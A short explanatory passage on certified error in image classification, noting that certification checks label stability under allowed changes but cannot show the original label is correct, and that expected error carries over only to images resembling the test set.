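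The certified error describes test images whose true labels are known. For a new image, an operator can compute the same ranges and check that no allowed change would produce a different label, but can't prove that the original label is right. The operator can expect about the same certified error on new images only if they resemble the test images.
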